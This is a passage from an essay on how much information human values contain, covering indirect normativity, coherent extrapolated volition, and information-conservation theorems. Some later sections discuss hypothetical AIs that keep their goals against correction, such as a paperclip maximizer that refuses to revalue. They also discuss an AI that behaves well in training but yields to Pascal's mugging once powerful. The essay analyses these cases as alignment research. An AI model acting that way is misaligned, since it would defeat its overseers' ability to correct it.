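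Zhao concludes that the justification requires moral realism in a broad sense, meaning that there must be moral truths, though human minds may be what makes them true. Anyone who thinks that moral claims merely express attitudes lacks this reason to accept a worse fit for the sake of simplicity, and would have to include the exceptions in a specification, which makes it longer.

The argument also depends on what counts as one feature. The acts on any list of wrong acts share the feature of being on that list. If such features are allowed, m grows to 2^n and the simple theory loses its advantage. To keep it, the theory's proponent must allow only features with short definitions. The ten-bit figure for "causes suffering" therefore holds only if suffering has a short definition, and a short formula has no advantage if its terms need long definitions.

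### Pointing to people

A specification by reference does not have to define pleasure or friendship. It can say where some people are and how to find out what they value. To see how long this would be, imagine a program that simulates the universe from its beginning, goes to the place and time at which the people live, and applies a rule for reading off their values. The program consists of these parts and some fixed code to join them, so

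K(target) ≤ K(physical laws and initial state) + K(where the people are) + K(how to read off their values) + constant.

This assumes that a program can simulate physics accurately enough and that the reading rule extracts the correct ranking. If moral facts don't depend on people, the inequality applies to the target only if the people consulted would give the right answers.

Nobody knows the complete laws of physics, but the equations discovered so far fit on a few pages, with a short list of measured constants. The address of the people is surprisingly cheap. The observable universe has a radius today of about 4.4 × 10^26 metres, so its volume is about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, and picking out one of them takes about 268 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, and picking out one second takes about 59 more. One cubic metre at one second therefore has an address of roughly 330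 bits, about as much as five of the utilitarian's sentences. Specifying the position to a thousandth of a millimetre and the time to a millionth of a second would add only 80 bits. (A program would also need a coordinate system, which should have a short definition.)

Chance events may require many more bits. If the laws leave some outcomes to chance, the laws and the initial state do not determine which creatures evolve, and an address in one possible history may be empty space in another. The program needs one more bit for each fifty-fifty outcome it has to reproduce, so reproducing our exact history would take an astronomical number of bits. Assuming that every outcome happens in some branch of reality does not help, because the program would then have to specify the branch.

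But the program has to produce only some history that contains people with the right values. If such histories make up one in 2^1,000 of the total, selecting one would add about 1,000 bits. Nobody knows the real proportion. An AI that lives among these people doesn't need those bits, because it is already in the right history and can observe them. The conditional description length, K(target|our world), therefore includes only the bits for the address and the reading rule, not those for the laws or chance events.

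Most of the difficulty is in the reading rule. A brain at a given address is an arrangement of matter, and the rule must distinguish the facts about that arrangement that are the person's values from those that are habits or mistakes. For example, someone who keeps smoking but says they want to stop might value cigarettes more than they admit, or might be acting against their values because of addiction. Recording the brain more precisely does not determine which description to use.

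*New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* proposes a rule that defines a brain's values as those its decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A commenter asked how anyone could measure whether a change was an unrelated distortion. Measuring this seems to require already knowing the person's values. According to Arbital, finding a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and returns their true values is also an unsolved problem.

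The inequality also holds trivially when the reading rule ignores the simulated universe and prints the target, but such a rule is as long as the target itself. Pointing to people shortens the specification only if some rule for consulting them is much shorter than the values it extracts.

### Letting the person work out the answer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that leaves most of the detail of the values to the person consulted. This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference, for instance to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the value of a possible world is how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The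 writer thinks these preferences probably can't be stated directly in a simple form, and admits to not knowing such a statement if one exists. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a related proposal in which humanity as a whole is consulted.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to give the idea a precise mathematical definition. According to *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the definition starts with brain-imaging data from one person and searches by brute force for a mathematical model that explains the data. It then describes a hypothetical environment in which the modelled person has a computer with unlimited time and memory. The person thinks for as long as they like and eventually outputs a number, perhaps by writing a program to calculate it. The AI's goal is to maximize that number.

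Nobody has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it with defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line even though n would be very hard to calculate exactly. Christiano hopes that an AI could reason about the person's likely conclusions much as we can. For example, it could infer that someone who reflected carefully would not approve of torture, and so avoid torture without simulating the reflection.

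This reading rule might be short. The imaging data would be large, but a scanner could collect them without anyone having to understand them. Zheng and Meister estimate that a record of the strength of every synapse, or connection between neurons, would take about 5 × 10^14 bits, which they consider far more than a brain needs to store. In principle, the 330-bit address could replace the scan, but using it would require simulating the universe.

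One commenter used such a replacement as an objection. Suppose we delete the brain imaging data and give the AI only a cryptographic hash, a string that is calculated from the data and is practically impossible to reverse. Under the new definition, the AI would have to search for the data that produce this hash and then continue as before. If the hash is long enough to identify the data uniquely, the goal has not changed, and we can still tell that torture is probably bad according to it, but the AI cannot because it has no practical way to recover the data. The commenter doubted that even the original data would let an AI with limited computing power form a usable model of a human.

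A hash needs about N bits to single out one brain scan from 2^N possible scans, so it can be much shorter than the scan only if most of the scan is redundant. The example still shows that two specifications of similar length can determine the same ranking even though only one of them is useful to an agent with limited time.

Other commenters doubted that one isolated person would give the right answer. Someone who spent a hundred years in a box might become resentful or mentally ill. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. But he conceded that the person's values might change. Someone who realized they existed only in a hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. Another commenter pointed out that if the person's values are partly selfish, the AI might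 serve the simulated person instead of anyone outside.

These problems could lengthen the specification, because the definition has to include every safeguard against them. Nobody knows whether a few safeguards would be enough. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate way to control an AI, though to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences. A contributor to the discussion of *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* sees the same ambition in two later proposals, PreDCA and QACI, which aim for the simplest possible method that works in one attempt.

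### Re-running evolution

The 100-state machine that Yudkowsky mentions in Arbital is an extreme example of a specification that is short but unusable. With two symbols, such a machine takes about 1,700 bits to write out, roughly 200 characters of ordinary computer text. If one did find human values by re-running evolution, and a rough match with humanity were close enough, it would refute any claim that those values have a Kolmogorov complexity of millions of bits.

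The machine would have to encode which species to keep. If it generated a hundred billion intelligent species in a fixed order, the position of the right one would take only 37 bits. But to find that position, somebody would have to examine the species using either a test for human-like values or a detailed description of humanity. So even if a machine this small exists, we have no practical way to identify it.

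Such a machine would not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim covers only usable specifications. But a defender of short specifications can fairly reply that human values might not contain much information even if every usable specification is long.

### Ceilings from biology

The information needed to produce a human being limits how complicated human values could be. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so takes two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, before compression. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate of the genome's contribution to the brain, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all genes are active in the brain.

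The rest of the information comes from experience, which Zheng and Meister estimate people take in and act on at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second, each worth about one bit because English is predictable. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day produces about 17 billion bits of behaviour. Zheng and Meister's upper limit on what a person could learn assumes 100 years without sleep, which gives about 30 billion bits. Adding the genome brings the total to less than 5 gigabytes.

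*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate estimates how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. For example, pressing a different key changes the outcome, but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister's table includes higher rates, such as 39 bits per second for speech, which would bring 80 years of behaviour to about 66 billion bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a criticism by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the low rate applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of the information in human behaviour.

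Much of a moral upbringing may also be unconscious, so it matters whether experience can shape a brain without passing through this narrow channel. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how it could do so on a large scale. They discuss kittens whose visual circuits changed because they were raised among vertical stripes. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that lines came from a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they would have acquired only about two bits. But that example concerns simple visual statistics, and a child's unconscious learning from other people could be much richer.

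Neither the genome nor a lifetime of behaviour measures how long a specification of someone's values must be. The genome also contains instructions for building kidneys, and it produces a person only with the help of a cell, a mother and years of upbringing. Someone given the genome would still have to grow or simulate the person and then apply a rule for extracting that person's values, so the hard term in the bound remains.

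A record of a person's behaviour includes mistakes and everything else they did, such as millions of keystrokes spent copying other people's words, but it leaves out choices they never had to make. For example, a wealthy person might die without anyone learning what they would have done in a famine. The record can therefore contain far more information than the person's values do and still fail to determine them.

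The figures suggest that a person's values take at most some tens of billions of bits to specify, if genes and experience together determine those values and the reading rule is short. This limit excludes the information needed to describe the machinery that turns a genome and a set of experiences into a person. A specification for many people could be longer, but it would need to include their shared genes and culture only once.

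### Dearnaley's estimate

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Dearnaley tried to estimate the length of a specification that an AI could actually use. He began with an upper bound similar to the genome figure. Given the genomes of humans and enough crop species to support farming, plus some biochemical and environmental data, a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate human societies and study them to determine what people value. He put the data at about 10 gigabytes, but thought this might be one or two orders of magnitude too high because some DNA is useless and viable genomes are constrained. The figure leaves out what history and social context contribute to values.

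Since the simulation would need an enormous amount of computing power, Dearnaley also asked what an AI of human or slightly greater ability would need to read before people could trust it with a task such as curing cancer. For a high estimate, he imagined a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. He put these at about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with many illustrations. This estimate is generous, since at 3,000 characters a page the text alone would be about 30 gigabytes, and it would compress to about 4 gigabytes at one bit per character.

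His low estimate comes from zookeepers, who keep most animals alive without simulating their cells. He guessed that ten books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine would be enough for one species, which comes to about 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with illustrations. He reached a similar figure for parenting. A handful of good parenting books, or about 10 megabytes, can noticeably affect how well people raise children, so he guessed that everything parents learn about the task amounts to about 100 megabytes. His range for human values is therefore 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, or roughly a billion to eight trillion bits, which he observed would fit on a USB stick.

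The parents in this estimate need little instruction because they already know most of what they would be taught. Dearnaley accepts that humans are naturally good at simulating one another's reactions, and he gives his AI a future language model to make up for lacking that ability. He does not count the model's length, since people would build it anyway. One commenter drew the natural conclusion that human values take much less information to specify given a snapshot of the internet, and that this shorter length is more relevant to an AI trained on such data.

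Most of the books Dearnaley counts contain facts, not values. A veterinary textbook explains which doses are fatal, but the wish to keep the animal alive takes one sentence to state. By the reasoning of the doctor with two drugs, Dearnaley's totals could be much larger than the information in the values alone. They could also be much too low for a full specification of human values, because a zoo is a poor standard for human life and Dearnaley says he was estimating only what an AI would need at the start to learn the rest safely. He suspects that a complete account of human values in a usable format, less compressed than the genome, "might be truly vast".

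## The case that reflection only passes on the information it is given

In Christiano's proposal, a person thinks for as long as they like and then reports a conclusion, which may be far more detailed than the instructions for the exercise. On one view, all of that detail was already in the inputs: the person, whatever they learned along the way and the rules they followed. Reflection can make a person's commitments explicit, but it adds no information about which actions are right. The main support for this view is a theorem of algorithmic information theory.

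### The length of a conclusion

Treat reflection as a computation f that takes a starting point x and outputs a revised set of values, f(x). Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant.

This holds because we can build a program that outputs f(x) by joining the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a short fixed program that runs the first, applies f to its output and prints the result. The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than this combination. The constant is the length of the fixed program, which is the same for every person and every reflection procedure.

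Suppose the starting point takes 10,000 bits to describe and the procedure takes 500. Even if the person reflected for a million years and filled a library with conclusions, the library would have a description length of at most about 10,500 bits, because anyone with the starting point and the procedure could reproduce it.

### How much a conclusion reveals about the target

A long conclusion can still be wrong, so the more important result concerns mutual information. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that for any target T,

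I(f(x):T) ≤ I(x:T) + K(f) + constant.

Suppose that someone who has the conclusion f(x) needs a further program of m bits to output the target. Someone who has only the starting point can apply f to it and then use the same m bits. The starting point therefore leaves at most m + K(f) bits of the target unspecified, plus a constant. Subtracting the unspecified bits from K(T) in each case gives the inequality. (The exact proof uses the shortest programs for x and f(x) in place of x and f(x) themselves.)

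The mathematician Leonid Levin discovered this law in the 1970s. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984), he explains it by remarking that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

In the earlier world of 1,000 situations with unrelated verdicts, suppose a person starts with 600 of the verdicts and follows a 50-bit procedure. Their conclusions contain at most about 650 bits about the table of verdicts, so at least about 350 are still missing. The inequality includes the 50 bits because a procedure can itself contain part of the target. If we treat the person and the procedure as a single input, the conclusions contain no more information about the target than that input does, up to a constant. A procedure designed without any knowledge of the verdicts almost certainly contributes very few of them.

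### When the starting point is rich enough

The inequality is only an upper bound, and it limits reflection only if the starting point lacks some of the needed information. The starting point might be an entire adult, whose genes and experience could amount to tens of billions of bits. If that person already has all 1,000 verdicts in some scattered, half-conscious form, the theorem allows reflection to recover the whole table. Showing that reflection will fall short therefore requires separate evidence that some of the needed bits are missing.

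The theorem also places little constraint on a person's starting values if the target is short. The utilitarian's instruction carries about 65 bits for an English speaker. If the reflection procedure takes 500 bits to describe, K(f) alone exceeds those 65 bits, and the inequality holds whatever the person started with.

The theorem also does not imply that conclusions are easy to reach. Description length ignores running time, so a starting point can determine a conclusion that would take longer than the age of the universe to work out. That conclusion could still be new to a reasoner with limited computing power.

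Reflection can make someone's judgements more accurate even while losing information. Suppose a case is equally likely to deserve a yes or a no, and a person has three independent gut reactions to it, each with an 80% chance of being right. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. In Shannon's measure, one reaction gives 0.28 bits of information about the right verdict, all three together give 0.59, and the majority alone gives 0.52. Going with the majority is therefore more accurate than trusting a single reaction, though it discards a little of the information in the three reactions.

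Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient if it keeps everything the data contain about the quantity of interest. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi) gives the example of a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, where the number of heads is a sufficient summary. For 1,000 tosses, that number takes about ten bits, while the full record takes up to 1,000 bits. Ideal reflection would similarly discard a person's errors and keep everything their reactions contain about the target. Bad reflection could discard the wrong things, and the theorem does not rule that out.

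### Chance and unfinished processes

Reflection might also involve chance. A person who tosses a coin to settle each of 1,000 undecided questions ends up with values that take about 1,000 more bits to describe, so the bound on K(f(x)) fails unless we count the coin tosses as input. But the tosses almost never add much information about the target, because, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain, the probability of gaining d bits is at most a constant times 2^(−d).

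*Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) gives a form of the result that makes the reason clear. The average of 2^gain over all possible outcomes of the tosses is at most a constant, where gain is the number of bits gained about the target. An outcome that gains 40 bits adds its probability times 2^40 (about a trillion) to this average, so such outcomes can occur only about once in a trillion attempts, up to the constant. This matches guessing, since someone who tosses a coin for each of 40 unrelated verdicts gets them all right about once in 2^40 attempts.

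If a trillion people (about 2^40) each made one attempt, one of them would probably succeed. But somebody would then have to identify the successful attempt. Picking one out of 2^40 takes 40 bits of information, which would come from whoever made the selection.

The law applies only to processes that finish. Vereshchagin describes a machine that receives a number n, runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and adds each program's output to a list when that program halts. The machine is simple and n takes only about log n bits to describe, but the complete list takes at least about n bits. For n = 1,000, an input of fewer than 20 bits leads to a list that takes at least about 1,000 bits to describe. However, the machine never stops, and no general method can determine when it has added its last entry.

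Someone might similarly define right action as whatever a person would believe to be right after the last revision in an endless process of reflection. The theorem does not cover this definition, but the definition's practical value is doubtful because an agent might never know that it had reached the final version. In addition, the extra information in Vereshchagin's list is about which programs halt, so it would help only if the target were related to such facts.

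One could also resist the theorem by denying that human reflection is a computation. Levin replies by postulating, as a physical principle he cannot prove, that objects in the physical world contain almost no information about uncomputable mathematical objects. For example, the library of all mathematical publications would contain almost no information about the complete list of true arithmetical statements shorter than ten billion symbols. Mathematicians have proved many of these statements, but their theorems follow from a few axioms and so contain few bits of information. If Levin is right, human insight cannot supply much of this information.

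### The sources of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is a detailed proposal for reflection on behalf of everyone alive, which makes it a good case for tracing where the information comes from. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words but not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

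Yudkowsky wants an AI to extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where these wishes agree, and leave matters open where they conflict or can't be predicted. Yudkowsky calls this procedure an "initial dynamic" because the AI's first task would be to find out what procedure people would want to replace it with.

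If we treat the whole exercise as one computation, then

K(result) ≤ K(people) + K(facts) + K(extrapolation rules) + K(combining rule) + K(random choices) + constant.

People supply most of the information about values. Yudkowsky says the six billion alive when he wrote "carry the seed complexity" of the future. When someone objects that a majority might vote away an inalienable right, he replies that an AI could learn of such a right only by asking the people who perceive it, because it is not recorded anywhere else.

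He makes a similar point about moral codes with ten commandments. Suppose human psychology has 245 separate drives and the commandments capture ten of them. An AI that reflects on those ten could recover the other 235 only if they follow from the ten or from something else it knows.

Facts, such as which box holds the diamond, come from the world. Fred needs only one bit of this information, and it changes his request but not his values, since he wanted the diamond all along.

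The programmers supply the extrapolation rules. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. This rule would produce an answer, but Fred would object to it. Even sensible rules need an initial standard of improvement because, in Yudkowsky's words, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." We can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more, and then use that definition in a further round, but we can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because the word has no meaning yet.

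The programmers also choose how to combine people's preferences. In one version, a clear and strong preference held by 10% of humanity could counter a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that such weights belonged in the initial dynamic, because they might make it too hard for people to change the rules later.

Some of the programmers' influence is easy to measure. Yudkowsky would allow them up to three attempts at a procedure, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He warns against looking through sixteen attempts, which would be four bits. He also considers appointing a Last Judge to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, which is one bit. The judge's answer could decide whether the project goes ahead, so a small number of bits can matter a great deal.

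The account ends with random choices. Yudkowsky jokes about rolling thirteen dice to set the program's random seed, which would add about 34 bits. He also expects that small accidents, such as a bird singing outside the programmers' window, could change the outcome.

How much this account matters depends on what makes the target correct. If right action is whatever the procedure outputs, the inputs determine it by definition and no information can be missing. If there are moral truths independent of the procedure, then, luck aside, the result can be right only to the extent that the inputs contain information about them. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a chain of moral reasoning that would convince any human who heard it with an open mind, but he thinks the procedure would find it if it existed.

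### Experience during reflection

Yudkowsky describes extrapolating a mind as a series of upgrades. The AI predicts what would happen if a person were given new knowledge, thought for a year, or spent fifty years growing up. A year of thought in a closed room could consist entirely of working through what the person already knew, but fifty years of growing up would include conversations, books, friendships and disappointments. Much of the change in the person could come from these experiences.

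At Zheng and Meister's rate, fifty years of waking life would bring in about 10 billion bits. That could be as much as they started with. If e is a record of the experience, the law gives

I(result:T) ≤ I((x,e):T) + K(f) + constant.

So a person can end up knowing much more about the target than they did at the start, but the extra information came from e, not from reflection.

The source of the information is less obvious when the fifty years take place in a simulation. Suppose the AI predicts how Ann would change after long discussions with Ben. Ben's side of the conversation comes from the AI's model of Ben, which is already among the inputs. If the AI invents a new acquaintance for Ann, that acquaintance comes from the AI's program, its other data and its random choices. A deterministic simulator with a short description can produce centuries of experience, but that experience contains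 no more information about the target than the simulator and its starting data do, up to a constant.

Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation could reveal which of our ordinary practices people will one day regard as we now regard slavery. If reflection only passes on the information it is given, any such discovery must come from the inputs, so it matters who is included. Suppose someone in 1800 had extrapolated only the slaveholders of one American state. Testimony from people who had been enslaved later helped change people's minds, and a model of the slaveholders might have contained very little of it.

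### Settings that an agent keeps

Even an agent that has all the information it needs may not use it to correct its values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, considers an AI that can rewrite itself. Some of its features could have any of several settings, and the AI prefers to keep whichever setting it has. These features are its reflectively consistent degrees of freedom.

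The main example is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people, and he does not want that. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would refuse a pill that made it want human welfare, for the same reason. Both agents are consistent, and becoming more intelligent gives neither a reason to change what it wants.

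Yudkowsky contrasts this with mistakes that an AI will probably fix as its general abilities improve, such as misunderstanding general relativity, losing at poker or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. Observation provides the information it needs to fix them, and fixing them helps it achieve nearly any goal. But if the AI wants paperclips, that is not a problem to fix by its own standards.

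The theorem about information does not explain this difference. The paperclip maximizer might read every book on ethics and understand exactly what people value. It would then have nearly all the information in the target, and a short instruction to act on that knowledge could be enough to change its goal, but it would have no reason to give itself that instruction. So reflection can fail either because the necessary information is missing or because the starting point includes no rule for using it.

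Yudkowsky thinks other features of an agent are stable in the same way as its goals. One is its decision theory, its method for choosing between acts. An agent that starts out judging acts only by what they cause may rewrite itself, but it won't necessarily end up with the same method as an agent that started out choosing the best overall policy in advance. Another is its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. The prior can make an agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens astronomical harm. An agent that multiplies the size of the harm by its tiny probability may decide to pay and see nothing to correct in that decision.

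A concept has a Humean degree of freedom when it depends on an agent's preferences (Yudkowsky, 2016, *Humean degree of freedom*). The term refers to David Hume, who argued that reason alone does not determine what we want. For example, an AI asked to report any important effects of a plan has to know which effects matter to the person asking. A concept that depends on general relativity is easy to define once an AI understands the physics, so its conditional description length given the facts is small. But "important effect" may need a long definition even for an AI that knows all the relevant physics.

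These stable settings also make it hard to know when reflection has succeeded. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that someone who tries to balance their moral principles and judgements stops when the whole is consistent, and that an error in setting up the process is likely to make them stop in the wrong place. A paperclip maximizer can also be perfectly consistent, so consistency is poor evidence that no information is missing.

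### Whether deferring to people fixes the settings

In the discussion below Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Christiano agreed that such settings would not correct themselves, but he saw two ways to get them right. Designers could work out the correct settings and build them in, or they could build an AI that defers to people's judgements, including the judgements people would make after reflection. He preferred deference because an AI would need the same ability in order to learn people's values. The AI could then use imperfect settings for a while and adopt better ones when people endorsed them.

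Yudkowsky replied that this might only be "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug", because the AI would need a model of the people it deferred to. He imagined a programmer who had never heard of Pascal's mugging. The AI might learn that a simple theory, such as adding up everyone's welfare and maximizing the expected total, predicted nearly all the choices people approved of. It would behave well in training but, after becoming powerful, give in to the first person who tried a Pascal's mugging on it.

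Christiano had already said he found such examples unconvincing for the systems he had in mind, which choose each act by predicting whether a person would approve of it. He thought the safeguards required for more ordinary cases would already rule out some of the strange failures, and that Pascal's mugging did not seem to arise. When Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano was picturing a superintelligence with access to brain scans, Christiano answered that he was just as confident about existing machine learning systems.

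The law about information helps show where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. Suppose an AI has records of 10,000 human decisions, none of which involve a mugging, and two models of the person fit these records equally well. One predicts that the person would pay, and the other predicts that they would refuse. If nothing else the AI knows bears on the question, its prior will decide between them, and the prior is one of the settings that deference was supposed to correct. But if the AI notices that the models disagree and asks the person, the answer supplies the missing bit. Deference can therefore bring in new information, but this helps only if the AI asks before it does something irreversible. Yudkowsky feared that a failure could kill people before anyone noticed it, and he thought Christiano was assuming that some other safeguard would catch it.

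An AI's questions also depend on what its designers left open. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a later version of this dispute, between Yudkowsky's organisation and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. In an imaginary conversation, people celebrate having built an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences instead of its own. The AI says it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, though it isn't sure which colour that is. People could tell it the colour, but it wouldn't ask whether they want the paperclips.

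## The case that reasoning produces new information

Mathematical proof looks like a counterexample to the view that reasoning adds no information to its premises. A few axioms and the rules of logic determine every theorem, so a complete list of the theorems takes hardly more bits to describe than the axioms do. Yet mathematicians spend years finding proofs, and they learn something when they succeed. If they gain information in some sense, a person who reflects on their values might gain it in the same sense.

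### The puzzle of deduction

Logicians have long found it hard to explain what a valid argument can teach anyone. *Hintikka on Information and Deduction* (Sagüillo, 2014) quotes a version of the puzzle from a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain the conclusion, and useless if the conclusion is not new. A conclusion supposedly can't be both new and contained in the premises, so no inference could be both valid and useful.

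A standard measure of information leads to the same result. It measures a statement's information by the possibilities the statement rules out, so a statement with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) explains that a valid conclusion never rules out a possibility that the premises leave open, so it adds no bits. The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted this and thought a theorem could be new only psychologically, to someone who had not noticed that the axioms committed them to it.

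Another philosopher, Jaakko Hintikka, called the lack of a better answer a "scandal of deduction". He distinguished a statement's depth information, which is everything that logic can extract from it, from its surface information, which is only the part it gives explicitly. Suppose that a barber shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and no other villagers. The barber cannot live in the village, because he would then shave himself if and only if he did not. The statement ruled this out from the beginning, though not explicitly, so working through the argument increases its surface information but leaves its depth information unchanged.

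Hintikka (2005) suggested in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that surface information be measured by how hard it is to eliminate such merely apparent possibilities. He considered both kinds of information factual because both affect what an agent decides. For example, someone who needed the barber might search the village before working through the argument, but not afterwards.

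Sagüillo objects that there is only one kind of information. In his view, the premises contain the conclusion whether or not anyone notices, and deduction lets a thinker know that they contain it. The dispute is largely about words, since both philosophers agree that the thinker learns something new, and an agent can act only on the consequences it has worked out.

D'Agostino and Floridi object on more practical grounds. Under Hintikka's measure, arguments that depend only on words like "and", "or", "not" and "if" yield no gain in information, because a mechanical procedure can check any such argument by listing every combination of true and false in a table. For an argument about 300 separate claims, the table would have about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for every argument of this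 kind. D'Agostino and Floridi conclude that such reasoning can be informative even though a mechanical procedure can check it in principle.

They propose measuring how informative an argument is by how much it relies on temporary suppositions. For example, a doctor might know that a patient has one of two infections and that a certain drug cures both. To conclude that the drug will work, the doctor supposes that the patient has one infection, then supposes the other, and finds that it works either way. Neither supposition is part of what the doctor knows. Arguments that need no suppositions are easy to check and, on this account, uninformative. Arguments with suppositions inside other suppositions are harder to check and more informative. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to arguments that use "all" and "some".

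### Description length with a time limit

Algorithmic information theory has its own ways to take a reasoner's limits into account. K(x) ignores running time. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, gives the usual remedies. The time-bounded description length K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt(x), sets no fixed limit but adds a charge for time:

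Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs that output x, of (program length + log of running time).

Suppose that a 200-bit rule determines whether an act is permitted in each of a million cases, that applying it to one case takes a computer an hour, and that the verdicts look like coin flips to anyone who has not run the rule. The full table of verdicts can be described in little more than 200 bits. But a reasoner with 1,000 hours of computing time can work out only 1,000 verdicts, and someone would have to supply the other 999,000 at about one bit each. So K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs the table within time t, is close to a million bits when t is small and falls to about 200 once t reaches the million hours, or 114 years, needed to complete the table.

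Levin's measure, Kt, gives a very different impression because it counts time logarithmically. At a billion steps a second, completing the table takes about 3.6 × 10^18 steps. The logarithm of that number is only 62, so Kt is at most about 262 bits, plus a constant. K^t is the better measure for someone with a deadline, because Kt hardly reflects the difference between an hour and a century.

In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a related quantity called logical depth. In one version, an object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is a small allowance. The table in the example has a depth of about 114 years if there is no faster way to compute it. A table of a million real coin flips is shallow, because its shortest program just contains the verdicts and prints them.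 A table that permits everything is also shallow. Depth therefore roughly measures how much computation went into an object, rather than how random or simple it is.

Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. If right action is deep in his sense, quick reflection can find it only from a starting point that is already deep. Human beings may already be deep, because evolution and thousands of years of culture amount to a very long computation. On this view, an adult might need only an afternoon to reach a conclusion that would take an astronomically long time to derive from a short description of the universe.

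These measures also make Yudkowsky's restriction to usable specifications precise. If his 100-state machine existed, human values would have a small K, but their K^t could still be enormous for any realistic t.

Time limits also explain how an argument can be valuable to someone whose commitments already imply its conclusion. Pass measures the value of a hint to a language model by how much it reduces the computation typically needed to produce a given answer. A hint worth b bits reduces that computation by a factor of 2^b. If a model typically uses a billion tokens (short pieces of text) to find a proof unaided, and a thousand with the hint, the hint is worth about 20 bits. The same hint might be worth almost nothing by Kolmogorov's measure, since the model could in principle have found the proof without it. A good moral argument could help a person in the same way.

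Pass warns that the measure depends on what counts as the answer. If someone attaches a long random string to a proof and the hint supplies the string, the measure assigns the hint many bits even though the hint doesn't help with the mathematics.

### Learning from deterministic rules

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed version of the claim that computation creates information. It begins with an apparent paradox. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both imply that a deterministic process cannot add information to its input, apart from the few bits in the process itself. But people learn from the results of deterministic processes all the time.

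One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Its inputs were the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, both of which have short descriptions. It played against itself for thousands of hours on specialized chips and produced a neural network whose megabytes of weights encode openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains little more information than the short program that produced it. (The program also uses random numbers, but a short pseudorandom generator can supply them.) Finzi and colleagues think that a theory that says AlphaZero learned almost nothing is missing something important.

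Their solution is to assume an observer with limited computing time and to separate what the observer can learn from what looks random. Let X be some uncertain data, and consider programs that assign a probability to each possible value of X and run within a time limit T. A program P can be used to compress the data, at a total cost of

length of P + average of log 1/P(X).

P\* is the program with the lowest total. The length of P\* is the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity) of X, and the average of log 1/P\*(X) is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns worth learning for an observer with this much time, and time-bounded entropy measures what the observer still cannot predict. A series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

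In the earlier world of 1,000 situations, the 100-bit rule would roughly correspond to the epiplexity and the list of 30 exceptions to the entropy, for an observer with time to run the rule.

### Proved and measured gains

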